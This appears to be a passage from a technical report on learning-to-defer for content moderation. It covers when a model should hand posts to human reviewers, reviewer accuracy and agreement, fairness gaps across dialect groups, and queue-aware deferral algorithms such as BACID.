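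### Adding a rejector to a finished model

A platform can't use joint training if it reaches a language model only through a company's interface and can't change the weights. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that joint methods don't apply to such "black-box" classifiers. Even with access to the weights, retraining a large model can cost too much, as Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) note in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*.

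The alternative is to leave the model as it is and train only the rejector. The best rule has the same form as before: defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's by at least the cost of a review. One way to apply it is confidence comparison, which Maithra Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019. For a language model, it could work like this:

1. The platform collects posts with their correct labels, the language model's decisions and reviewers' decisions.
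2. It trains a small model to predict whether the language model is right about a post.
3. It trains another small model to predict whether the reviewer is right.
4. It defers a post when the reviewer's predicted chance is higher by more than the price of a review.

Bachar and colleagues' system has the second step but not the third. It estimates only the language model's chance of being right, so it would send post B to a person.

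The rejector needs more information than the model's score. Madras and colleagues found that two thresholds on the score couldn't adapt to their unreliable stand-in for a human reviewer, because the score didn't show which group a case belonged to. They had to give the rejector the details of the case as well. In moderation, those could be the post's text, language or topic.

Soen and colleagues make it easier to change how much the system defers. Their method trains a score for how much more typical a post is of those the model handles well than of those the reviewer handles well. The platform defers posts that score below a cut-off, and it can move the cut-off without retraining when the number of available reviewers changes. Some earlier methods can't do this because they build a penalty for deferring into the training.

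A platform could also choose what the reviewer sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a system to decide both who should handle an item and which extra information to fetch for them, with a fee for each.

Suppose a language model has a 22% chance of misjudging a post from a long argument. A reviewer who sees only the post has a 20% chance, and each review counts as 0.05 of a mistake. The total is 0.22 for the model and 0.25 for the reviewer, so the model should decide. If fetching the whole thread adds another 0.04 but cuts the reviewer's chance of error to 8%, the reviewer's total falls to 0.17, and the platform should defer the post with the thread attached. A rejector that can only defer posts without the thread would leave this one with the model. Montreuil and colleagues didn't test their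 method on moderation, so the size of any gain there is unknown.

### The hate speech experiment

Mozannar and Sontag tested learned deferral with three simulated reviewers on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. A language model estimated whether each tweet was in African-American English, a dialect that automated systems often handle worse, and two of the reviewers had different accuracy depending on this estimate. The first reviewer was right about 90% of the time on all tweets. The second was right 75% of the time on tweets in African-American English and 90% on the others, and the third had these two rates reversed.

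The classifier was a small neural network. The researchers compared learned deferral, which used their surrogate loss, with confidence comparison. They also included an "oracle", which trained the classifier separately but was given each tweet's dialect group and the reviewer's exact accuracy on that group. The table shows the accuracy of the final decisions, averaged over five random splits of the data.

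| | Reviewer equally accurate on both groups | Reviewer less accurate on African-American English | Reviewer less accurate on other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 89.76% | 84.28% | 80.40% |
| Classifier alone | 88.26% | 88.26% | 88.26% |
| Confidence comparison | 93.22% | 92.42% | 90.60% |
| Learned deferral | 93.36% | 92.91% | 90.42% |
| Oracle | 93.57% | 93.22% | 91.09% |

All three ways of combining the classifier and reviewer were clearly better than either alone. With the reviewer who was less accurate on African-American English, confidence comparison cut the classifier's error rate from 11.7% to 7.6%. Learned deferral cut it to 7.1%, or about 49 fewer mistakes per 10,000 tweets than confidence comparison. That difference may be due to chance, because the results varied by 0.17 percentage points for learned deferral and 0.40 for confidence comparison. With the third reviewer,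 confidence comparison did slightly better.

The gain was small because even the oracle was only 0.8 points ahead of confidence comparison. The reviewer's accuracy depended only on dialect, which a separate model can learn to recognise from the text. The classifier was also flexible enough, and had enough training data, to learn the whole task without concentrating on one part of it.

Learned deferral did much better elsewhere in the same paper. The 6.39-point gain came when the classifier was too simple for the whole task, and another large gain came when training data was scarce. In that second test, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and simulated a reviewer who was perfect on five categories and guessed on the rest. With only 2,000 training images, learned deferral was right 70.12% of the time and confidence comparison 62.33%. Part of that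 gain came from extra reviewing, because learned deferral sent 64% of images to the reviewer and confidence comparison sent 27%.

A test on chest X-rays avoids this problem by comparing the methods at the same share of reviews. The simulated radiologist was always right when the X-ray showed a medical device and right 70% of the time when it didn't. Learned deferral's best AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than confidence comparison's, depending on the condition. The gains generally grew as the radiologist's accuracy became more uneven. When the radiologist was equally accurate on all X-rays, confidence comparison did no better than a plain threshold, as the proof by Madras and colleagues suggests.

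The hate speech experiment did not include a plain confidence threshold. Mozannar and colleagues added one in 2023, using the same tweets but a different classifier. They also replaced the simulated reviewer with a label picked at random from those that real people had given each tweet, and treated the consensus label as correct.

| Method | Accuracy on the tweets |
|---|---|
| Plain confidence threshold | 92.6% |
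| The 2023 loss | 92.4% |
| Confidence comparison | 92.1% |
| Verma and Nalisnick's loss | 91.9% |
| The 2020 loss | 91.3% |

The simplest method performed best. One likely reason is that the "reviewer" changed from tweet to tweet, so the methods had few consistent strengths and weaknesses to learn. On a platform, the same people review the same kinds of post for months, so their habits may be easier to predict.

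The threshold also did well on other tasks. The 2023 benchmark includes nine tests that use real human decisions about tweets, photographs, X-rays and criminal cases. The plain threshold was more accurate than the new loss in five of them and more accurate than confidence comparison in six, though often by less than a percentage point. Mozannar and colleagues still recommend trying confidence comparison first because, they say, it often performs well and beats a plain threshold. Their results with real reviewers don't support the claim that it beats the threshold.

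A moderation team can easily check whether training the model around its reviewers would help by measuring their accuracy on a sample of reliably labeled posts, broken down by language, dialect, topic and rule. If accuracy is about the same everywhere, a threshold is enough. If reviewers are much worse at one kind of post, the team can start by deferring fewer of those posts, which needs no new training method.

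### How deferral can widen the gap between groups

Mozannar and Sontag also measured false positives, tweets that the system flagged as hateful or offensive when they were neither. The table shows the gap in false positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| | Reviewer equally accurate on both groups | Reviewer less accurate on African-American English | Reviewer less accurate on other tweets |
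|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Classifier alone | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Confidence comparison | 0.449 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Learned deferral | 0.294 | 0.37 | 0.231 |
| Oracle | 0.32 | 0.449 | 0.15 |

With the fair reviewer, confidence comparison raised the classifier's gap from 0.226 to 0.449, even though the reviewer alone had a gap of only 0.03. Overall accuracy also rose by five points, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

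Confident mistakes could produce this result. For example, a classifier might wrongly flag 40 of 100 harmless tweets from one group and 17 of 100 from another, a gap of 23 points. The system might defer 30 of each group's tweets to a reviewer who wrongly flags 10% of them.

In the first group, the classifier is confident in most of its mistakes, so only 2 of the 40 are among the deferred tweets. The reviewer adds 3 new mistakes, which brings the total to 41. In the second group, 15 of the 17 mistakes are among the deferred tweets, and the total falls to 5. The gap grows to 36 points, although the reviewer sees the same number of tweets from each group and is equally accurate on both.

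Combining a biased classifier with a biased reviewer can also narrow the gap. Confidence comparison reduced it to 0.15 with the reviewer who was less accurate on other tweets, probably because that reviewer's extra mistakes affected the group the classifier had treated better. This hardly helped anyone, since overall accuracy was almost three points lower than with the fair reviewer. A platform therefore has to measure the final decisions, because measuring the classifier and the reviewers separately can't show how the whole system treats each group.

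Better information about the reviewer doesn't solve the problem either. The oracle had the fair reviewer's exact accuracy and still widened the gap to 0.32, because its only objective was to reduce total errors. Protecting a group requires a different objective.

Madras and colleagues add a penalty to the combined loss when error rates differ between groups. In their simulations with a heavily biased decision-maker, the trained system deferred at different rates for the two groups, which offset some of the bias. Mozannar and colleagues show how to require equal error rates across groups for a simple classifier and rejector. In moderation, the requirement should apply separately to wrongful removals and missed harm. Otherwise, a system could meet it by removing too many of one group's posts and leaving up too much abuse in another's.

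If the platform can't retrain its model, it can still apply such a requirement to the rejector, for example by setting different thresholds for each group. Either way, it needs to know or guess which group a post belongs to, at least for the posts it uses in training. For dialect, that means relying on another model that also makes mistakes.

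## Reviewers who err, differ and react to deferral

Learning to defer requires an estimate of how often reviewers are right, and that estimate has to stay accurate once the system starts choosing which posts they review. Reviewers make mistakes, differ from one another and get tired. They may also judge a post differently when they know that a model passed it to them.

### The cost of an imperfect reviewer

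In the earlier cost example (missed harm 10, wrongful removal 4, review 0.5), a perfect reviewer was worth consulting when a post's probability p of breaking a rule was between 0.05 and 0.875. Suppose the reviewer instead catches 85% of violations and clears 90% of harmless posts. Deferring a post then costs:

0.5 + p × 0.15 × 10 + (1 − p) × 0.10 × 4 = 0.9 + 1.1p

Keeping the post costs 10p and removing it costs 4 − 4p, so:

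- deferring costs less than keeping when 0.9 + 1.1p < 10p, or p > 0.9 / 8.9, which is about 0.10;
- deferring costs less than removing when 0.9 + 1.1p < 4 − 4p, or p < 3.1 / 5.1, which is about 0.61.

The most useful reviews also lower the expected loss by less. At p = 0.29, where keeping and removing each have an expected loss of about 2.86, a review now lowers that loss by 1.64 instead of 2.36.

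The upper threshold falls so far because a reviewer's "keep" is weak evidence that a post is harmless when the post probably breaks a rule. Of 1,000 posts with a p of 0.8, 800 are violations. The reviewer clears 120 of those and 180 of the 200 harmless posts, so 40% of the cleared posts break a rule. Leaving all 300 cleared posts up costs 1,200, and removing them all costs 720. The platform would therefore do better to remove these posts whatever the reviewer says, so it shouldn't pay for a review.

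A reviewer can also be too inaccurate to help with any post. At these prices, a reviewer who is equally good at spotting violations and harmless posts has to be right more than about 59% of the time. If all errors count the same and reviews are free, the reviewer only has to be right more often than the model on the deferred items. In the river-temperature test by Yu and colleagues, that break-even point was about 93%, so a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the results worse.

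An accuracy figure also means little unless we know what kind of posts it was measured on. If our reviewer read 100,000 random posts, of which 200 broke a rule, and wrongly removed 10% of the harmless ones, they would remove 9,980 posts wrongly and 170 correctly. A reviewer who leaves up 90% of harmless borderline posts must therefore leave up nearly all harmless ordinary posts to be useful on a random sample.

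### How often reviewers agree

Platforms publish little about how often their reviewers are right. Pinterest checks its labels against answers from its own policy experts, but *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives only relative results. A language model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and the majority verdict of three reviewers differed measurably from a single reviewer's.

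Researchers more often measure agreement. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, took 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled as rude and 786 that it had not labelled. Two of the researchers independently judged each post under Bluesky's definition. Any two of the three judgments (Bluesky's and the two researchers') matched on 83% to 92% of posts. If two people make independent mistakes equally often on a yes-or-no question, those figures imply each is right about 91% to 96% of the time. Shared mistakes would make the true figure lower.

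Raw agreement is misleading when violations are rare. If two people each call 2% of posts scams, they will agree on about 96% by chance. Researchers therefore use kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators looking for scams agreed on more than 97% of posts, but their average kappa across languages was only 0.25.

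The table also includes two other studies. In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026), Dutch police specialists classified real images and videos, many showing child sexual abuse, as part of their normal work. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) asked annotators about Arabic posts from Facebook.

| Study | Judgment | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Rottier and colleagues | Illegal videos, judged separately | 0.81 |
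| Rottier and colleagues | Illegal images, judged separately | 0.60 |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Hateful, offensive or neutral | 0.50 |
| *Who Should Set the Standards?* | Breaks Facebook's rules | 0.52 |
| *Who Should Set the Standards?* | Should come down, in the annotator's own opinion | 0.37 |

The studies used different kinds of kappa and different mixes of content, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. But even specialists who do this work every day disagreed about some images. They told the researchers that a person's age was hard to estimate, especially across ethnicities. They also sometimes classified an image as abuse because they recognised it as part of a known series, even though the image alone showed no abuse.

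Moderators also overrule one another in practice. *The Gray Area* (2026), which draws on 4.3 million entries from Reddit's moderation logs, found that about one case in seven was in dispute, including disputes over bots' decisions. In the EU, Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content between April 2025 and March 2026. Users choose which decisions to dispute, and software made some of those decisions, so the 59% is not an error rate for reviewers.

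### Estimating each reviewer's accuracy

A platform can test reviewers by mixing posts with known answers into their queues. The answers usually come from policy experts, whose time is expensive, so there are few test posts. If a reviewer gets about 85% of 50 test posts right, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. The platform needs separate samples of violations and harmless posts, and further samples for each language or rule.

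Another method is to send the same post to several reviewers and infer their accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Most systems build on a 1979 model by Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene, which works roughly like this:

1. Start with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's view.
2. Estimate how often each reviewer catches violations and how often each clears harmless posts, as if those answers were correct.
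3. Recalculate the probability that each post breaks a rule, giving more weight to the reviewers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Weighting reviewers' votes by their accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose 30% of deferred posts break a rule. One reviewer catches 95% of violations and clears 98% of harmless posts, while two others each catch 60% and clear 80%. If the first says "remove" and the other two say "keep", the post has an 84% chance of breaking a rule.

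Facebook built a system of this kind called CLARA, which can also use a machine-learning model's score as evidence. The company's researchers describe it in Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020), *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*. CLARA requests another review only when confidence in the answer is too low. If a post has a 40% chance of breaking a rule, and reviewers catch 85% of violations and clear 90% of harmless posts, one "remove" decision raises the chance to 85% and a second raises it to 98%. A platform that wants 95% certainty therefore needs the second review but not a third. In use, CLARA needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting. *CLARA*, the paper on the system, reports that the system's estimates of how common violations are also stayed unbiased when the quality of reviewers changed.

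The calculation assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent. But a post that confuses one reviewer is likely to confuse the next, and the CLARA team noticed that mistakes correlated with task difficulty. Two matching answers on a hard post are therefore weaker evidence than the 98% suggests.

Meta's later system, Theodon, lets each reviewer's accuracy vary with the model's score. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example from outside moderation, a worker who labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. When the score was higher, the worker was more likely to recognise a positive sentence but also more likely to call a negative one positive.

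If moderators behave the same way, the fixed rates of 85% and 90% are too simple. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of violations on high-scoring posts but clears only 75% of the harmless ones. The expected loss from deferring is then 1.5 − 0.5p, and the upper threshold rises from 0.61 to about 0.71.

The gain from this extra detail was small on the film reviews. The researchers scored each method's ranking of the sentences on a scale where 1 is perfect, with three labels per sentence:

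| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of workers who said "positive" | 0.917 |
| Workers weighted by estimated accuracy | 0.928 |
| The same, plus the classifier's score | 0.960 |
| Theodon, where accuracy varies with the score | 0.965 |

Most of the improvement came from combining the human labels with the classifier's score, so a platform that uses the score to send posts to reviewers and then relies only on their answers loses useful evidence.

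### Whose answer counts as correct

All these estimates need a standard of truth, usually the majority opinion among reviewers. The best reason to use it is that it cancels out careless mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time.

Majority voting preserves mistakes that most reviewers share. Suppose nine of ten reviewers misread a dialect phrase as an insult, while the tenth, who grew up speaking the dialect, reads it correctly. A statistical model that starts from the majority answer will rate the tenth reviewer as unreliable and give that person's answers less weight. The platform would then send dialect posts to the nine who misread them. The problem would show up only if reviewers were tested against answers from people who know the dialect.

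Who reviews posts affects whom moderation protects. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) links participation gaps in crowdsourced moderation to unequal protection from posts that people perceive as toxic.

Some posts may have no single correct answer. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020), which introduces software for Dawid and Skene's model, aims to estimate each item's true class only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Written rules reduce disagreement. In the Arabic study, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.37 to 0.52 when annotators applied Facebook's rules instead of their own opinions. But the rules left many disagreements unresolved, and following them consistently doesn't show that they are good rules.

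Organisations differ in how they decide which label is correct. Pinterest treats its policy experts' reading of the written policy as correct. The Dutch police add an item to their database of illegal material only after three matching votes. Expert answers are a reasonable standard for checking whether reviewers apply a policy as written, but a platform that wants to know whether its users feel abused needs to ask the people the posts target. A reviewer could score well against the experts' answers and badly against those of the people targeted.

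### Choosing among several reviewers

When reviewers differ, the system has to decide whether to defer and to whom. Without workload limits, the best rule is to defer to the reviewer most likely to be right about a post if that reviewer is more likely to be right than the model.

Workload limits change the answer. Suppose 100 slang posts and 100 scam posts are waiting, and each of two reviewers can handle 100. The table shows how often each reviewer is right:

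| | Slang posts | Scam posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Reviewer 2 | 70% | 85% |

Reviewer 1 is better at both slang and scam posts but can't review them all. If reviewer 1 takes the slang and reviewer 2 the scams, they get 180 posts right, compared with 160 if they swap. The stronger reviewer should therefore take the posts where their lead is largest. If the model gets 88% of the scam posts right, it should decide all of them, which brings the total to 183 and leaves reviewer 2 free.

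A real system would compare expected costs instead of accuracy and solve the same problem for thousands of posts and reviewers. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier framework, DeCCaF, that handles several reviewers, unequal error costs and workload limits. They also cite probabilistic methods for handling missing annotations, which are normal in moderation because one to three people see a typical deferred post. Many training methods require every reviewer's answer to every post.

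Adding reviewers can also make training less reliable. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each reviewer needs a separate "defer" output, and all the outputs must add up to 1. If a post has a 60% chance of breaking a rule and a single reviewer is right about it 90% of the time, the ideal outputs are 0.32 for "remove" and 0.47 for "defer". With ten identical reviewers, they are 0.06 for "remove" and 0.09 for each reviewer. Deferring is still the right choice, but the gap has shrunk from 0.16 to 0.03, so a small error in training can lead the model to choose "remove" instead.

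Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that this loss also gives too much weight to easy items. If six of eight reviewers judge a training post correctly, that post counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. One proposed repair rewards only the correct reviewer for whom the model's output is highest. This lowers the outputs for the other correct reviewers, so a specialist in a rare kind of post can lose out to a generalist whose output started slightly higher.

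To solve this, they give the model a separate output for each reviewer, which estimates only that reviewer's chance of being right. Of the methods they compared on two datasets of small photographs and one of forest types, only this one both stayed stable as they added reviewers and kept using rare specialists. They did not test it on moderation.

Reviewers also go off shift, leave, and become more or less accurate. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps learning while in use. For each item, it chooses between the model's answer and one of the reviewers available at the time, then learns only whether that choice was right. It sometimes chooses at random, because otherwise it would never detect improvement in a reviewer it had stopped choosing.

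Under the paper's assumptions, the method's average performance approaches that of the best fixed strategy of the same simple type. Progress may be slow, since halving the guaranteed limit on this gap can take eight times as many decisions. The method is also harder to use in moderation than its description suggests, because a platform rarely finds out whether a decision was right unless someone appeals or audits it. Its random choices would also send some threats to people whom the system expects to misjudge them.

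### What reviewers do when they know

Most deferral research assumes that people would judge a post the same way whether or not a model sent it to them. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with 196 online participants. Each person identified the main object in 20 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as bear and boat, so the study did not test moderation itself.

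The system used confidence comparison to choose which photographs to delegate to people. One group knew that an AI had delegated the photographs to them. A second group also worked on delegated photographs but didn't know that they had been delegated, and a third worked on a random selection.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Delegated photographs, participants knew | 84.5% |
| Delegated photographs, participants did not know | 83.7% |
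| Random photographs | 67.1% |

The large gap between the first two groups and the third shows that the system picked photographs people were good at classifying. The classifier would have classified only 60% of the delegated ones correctly. Combined accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the classifier alone, which implies the system delegated about 17% of the photographs.

Comparing the first two groups tests the effect of knowing. The difference of 0.8 points was not significant, though with about 65 people in each group the experiment could have missed a real difference of three or four points. Hemmer and colleagues also found that participants given delegated photographs felt more confident in their abilities, and they argue that this confidence improved performance. But they measured confidence after the task, so people may have felt confident because they had just found the photographs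 easy.

The result may not carry over to moderation. The photographs were harmless, the task took about ten minutes, and learning that an AI had deferred a picture of a bear gave no hint about the answer. A moderator who knows that the system defers suspicious posts may start to expect violations and remove more posts.

### Seeing an earlier answer

A review tool could also show the model's answer. Hemmer and colleagues cite research in which explanations led people to rely too much on an AI's advice, particularly when the advice was wrong. This risk is serious for deferred posts, which the system selects partly because the model often gets them wrong. Suppose the model is right about 60% of deferred posts and a reviewer working alone is right about 88%. If the reviewer accepts the model's answer on a quarter of the posts, accuracy falls to 81%.

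The police experiment is the closest test on moderation work, although it showed reviewers their colleagues' earlier votes rather than a model's answer. Agreement (kappa) was 0.67 on 1,000 items that the specialists judged without seeing earlier votes, and 0.89 on another 1,031 items where they could see them.

That rise doesn't show that their decisions improved. Reviewers who see a colleague's vote may notice a detail they missed, or they may go along with a mistake. Rottier and colleagues could not separate these effects because they defined the correct answer as the one that received three matching votes. The items also differed between the two phases. The reviewers said that seeing colleagues' votes was useful support, but that each person should remain responsible for their own decision.

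Showing reviewers the model's answer also distorts the statistical estimates of accuracy, because a reviewer who copies the answer looks as reliable as one who checks the post. A platform that shows the answer can still hide it on a random sample of posts and measure accuracy only on those.

### Effort and fatigue

Reviewers may put in less effort as the model improves. *Who Should Do What?* assumes a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against its benefits and adjusts to the model's accuracy. The evidence comes from mathematical analysis and numerical simulations, not from people or moderation tasks.

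Suppose a careful reading takes one minute, and the reviewer thinks that catching an error is worth 20 minutes of work. Checking the model's answer is then worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the model improves and its error rate on these posts falls from 10% to 4%, the reviewer stops checking, and the error rate of the final decisions could rise from almost zero to 4%.

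Fatigue can have a similar effect. The CLARA paper lists fatigue and pressure as common causes of simple mistakes but gives no figures for how quickly accuracy falls. If a tired reviewer catches 75% of violations instead of 85% and still clears 90% of harmless posts, the range of violation probabilities worth deferring in the cost example shrinks from 0.10–0.61 to 0.11–0.51. A platform that measures accuracy only at the start of a shift would keep sending tired reviewers posts that the model should decide.

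Extra reviews add to the strain on reviewers when the material is disturbing. One organisation in the police study dropped from three reviews per image to two after an internal evaluation found that the third added little. In the experiment, however, a third reviewer exposed disagreement in 8% of cases, so dropping the third review can leave some disagreements unnoticed. Changes to the review tool may reduce the strain without giving up a second opinion. Rottier and colleagues cite studies in which showing images blurred or in greyscale made them less upsetting without significantly reducing accuracy.

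## Deferring into a queue that fills up

When reviewers are busy, reviewing one post makes another wait longer or go without a review. The rule that sets the two thresholds can add the resulting loss to the price of a review.

### Scarcity as an added price

In the main cost example (missed harm 10, wrongful removal 4, review 0.5), a platform with perfect reviewers defers posts whose probability p of breaking a rule is between 0.05 and 0.875. Suppose five such posts arrive, but reviewers have time for only two.

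| Post | p | Expected loss without review | Gain from a review that costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

All five posts are worth reviewing, but reviewing posts 3 and 4 is the best use of the two slots. The platform can get the same result by adding 1.5 to the cost of a review, which raises it to 2 and narrows the deferral range to between 0.20 and 0.50. Only posts 3 and 4 fall inside that range. Adding any amount between 1.0 and 1.7 would select the same two posts.

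Economists call this a shadow price, the gain the platform would get from one more slot. Here, that slot would go to post 2, for a gain of 1.0. With enough slots for all five posts, the shadow price is zero.

DeCCaF, the framework from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, uses workload limits instead of a penalty for each deferral. These limits suit a batch of posts that the platform can see all at once. In a live feed, the platform has to decide on post 2 before it knows whether posts 3 and 4 are coming. A penalty lets it do that, but the right penalty depends on what arrives next and how many reviewers are working.

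### Why fixed thresholds fail when the load varies

Suppose a model with two fixed thresholds defers 500 posts an hour, day and night. Reviewers can handle 700 posts an hour during the 12 daytime hours and 400 an hour during the 12 nighttime hours. Over 24 hours they have time for 13,200 posts, and only 12,000 arrive.

Even so, the queue grows by 100 posts an hour overnight and reaches 1,200 by morning. If reviewers work in order of arrival, the last post of the night waits about 1.7 hours. The reviewers need six hours to clear the backlog. In the six hours after that, they could review 200 more posts an hour than the thresholds send them, so 1,200 possible reviews go unused. Thresholds that moved closer together at night and further apart in the afternoon would shorten the waits and use the reviewers' spare time.

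Waiting times also rise very steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. Makhijani and colleagues show this with an example from QUEST, Facebook's queue simulator. A manager considers moving one queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to reviewers in Texas:

| | Reviewer hours | Hours of work | Share of time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
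| After the move | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

The work increases by about 3%, but the average time to a decision rises sevenfold, from about three minutes to 22. Spare time falls from 59 hours to seven. With so little spare time, reviewers are still working through one burst of posts when the next arrives. Thresholds that defer slightly too many posts can therefore cause long delays for every deferred post.

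Facebook built a simulator because the standard formulas for queues did not fit its system. Those formulas usually assume that work arrives at a steady rate, that there are enough staff and that the harm from delay is known in advance. At Facebook, arrivals and staffing change over time, demand can exceed capacity, and the harm from delay depends on a post's future views and its severity, which nobody knows until someone reviews it. Live experiments are also hard to interpret, because one reviewer may work on several queues and a change to one affects the others. The simulator replays past posts and reviewers' schedules to estimate what a change would do. It lets managers compare settings before adopting them, but it does not supply a rule for adjusting the thresholds from minute to minute.

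### Posts, reviewers and delay in one model

Lykouris and Weng designed such a rule using a model of the whole process. In the model, at most one post arrives in each short period of time. The system has access to the post's type, a set of features that software can extract, such as whether the post contains a sensitive word. Only a reviewer can see how harmful the post actually is.

Each post does some amount of harm in every period that it stays up. This amount is negative for a benign post, and removing the post loses that much value in each period. Posts of the same type can do different amounts of harm. For example, the same insult can be abuse in one post and a joke between friends in another.

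The system can misjudge a post because it has too little data on posts of that type to estimate their average cost accurately. Reviewing more similar posts solves this problem. Posts of the same type also vary, so the system can misjudge a post even when its estimate of the average is exact. In that case, only reviewing the post itself helps.

Each type also has a lifetime, the number of periods during which people view the post. A decision made after that makes no difference. The number of reviewers changes from period to period, and some types take longer to review than others. For example, a video might take longer than a text post.

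When a post arrives, the system keeps it up if the average cost of its type is zero or less, and removes it otherwise. If the system also defers the post, its initial decision stands until a reviewer confirms or reverses it.

These two invented types show why average harm is a poor guide to what needs review:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible costs per period | +1 or −1, equally likely | +10 (80%) or −10 (20%) |
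| Average cost | 0 | 6 |
| Expected loss from keeping | 0.5 | 8 |
| Expected loss from removing | 0.5 | 2 |
| Model's decision | Keep | Remove |
| Loss that a review could avoid | 0.5 | 2 |

Reviewing a type B post avoids four times as much loss as reviewing a type A post, because one in five type B removals is a serious mistake. Two thresholds on the average loss would still defer type A, which is exactly on the borderline, and could let the model remove every type B post. Ranking by uncertainty would also put type A first, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for type A and 0.16 for type B.

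The comparison depends on the model's assumption that reviewers are always right. Suppose they misjudge 15% of posts of each type. Their mistakes then cause an average loss of 0.15 per type A post and 1.5 per type B post, so a review reduces the expected loss by 0.35 for type A and 0.5 for type B. If reviewers misjudge more than one post in six, their time is better spent on type A, even though type B posts have higher stakes.

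### How BACID sets the price

Lykouris and Weng call their algorithm BACID, short for "balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay". It weighs the loss from leaving a post to the model against the congestion from deferring it.

Let r be the loss per period that a review could avoid and ℓ the post's lifetime. If nobody reviews the post, the expected loss is r × ℓ. The paper calls this idiosyncrasy loss, because it comes from differences between posts of the same type. If a reviewer finishes with the post after d periods, before its lifetime ends, the expected loss is r × d. But the deferred post takes up reviewing time and makes other posts wait.

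The algorithm estimates that congestion from Q, the number of posts of the same type already in the queue. It defers a new post if:

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

The constant β sets how readily the system defers posts. The paper sets β to 1/√(K × ℓmax), where K is the number of types and ℓmax is the longest lifetime.

Suppose A and B are the only types, and both have a lifetime of 200 periods. Then β is 1/√400, or 0.05. For type A, β × r × ℓ is 0.05 × 0.5 × 200, or 5, so the system defers a new post only if five or fewer type A posts are waiting. For type B the limit is 20. Equivalently, the system defers a post only if its avoidable loss is at least 20 times the number of posts of its type already waiting. With three type A posts in the queue, this threshold is 60 and the avoidable loss is 100, so the system defers a fourth. With six in the queue, the threshold is 120, so the model's decision on the next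 one stands.

The system defers less when reviewers go home for the night and the queues fill up, and more when they return and the queues shrink. The rule doesn't need a forecast of arrivals or staffing, because the length of the queue already shows whether there is too much work.

A post's lifetime matters as much as the stakes, because a serious mistake on a post that disappears quickly can do less total damage than a small mistake on one that stays visible for weeks. If people viewed type B posts for only 20 periods, the avoidable loss would be 40, and the system would defer a new one only if two or fewer posts were already waiting.

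To choose which post to review next, BACID multiplies the length of each type's queue by how quickly reviewers can handle that type. It then picks the oldest post of the type with the highest result. If both types take equally long to review and the queue holds five type A posts and 12 type B posts, reviewers take a type B post. This calculation doesn't include the severity of harm, but severity still affects the choice because it allowed type B's queue to grow longer.

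In Lykouris and Weng's simulations, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion, even when those rules could adapt to changes in arrivals and staffing. A rule that adjusts its thresholds to these changes but ignores the posts already waiting therefore misses some of the benefit.

### How far BACID can fall short

Lykouris and Weng measure performance by average regret, which is how much more BACID loses per period than an idealised benchmark. The benchmark divides time into windows of up to w periods. Within each window, reviewers can handle as many posts as they have time for, and no post waits for review.

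The paper proves that, apart from constants and slow-growing factors:

average regret of BACID ≤ w × √(K × ℓmax) + K

The first term grows with the square root of a post's lifetime, so it only doubles if posts stay visible four times as long. A policy whose regret is proportional to the lifetime would have four times the regret.

Leaving everything to the model is one such policy, and so is sending everything to people. Suppose one post arrives each period, all posts are of one type with a lifetime of 100 periods, and reviewers finish one post every two periods. Reviewers sit idle if the model handles every post. Deferring every post makes the queue grow by one post every two periods. After about 100 periods the queue holds 50 posts, and a new post waits 100 periods for review. From then on, if reviewers work in order of arrival, every review comes too late to matter.

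A fixed threshold can do equally badly. If it defers only some types of post, every post that arrives for a while may be a type it leaves to the model, and the reviewers will have nothing to do.

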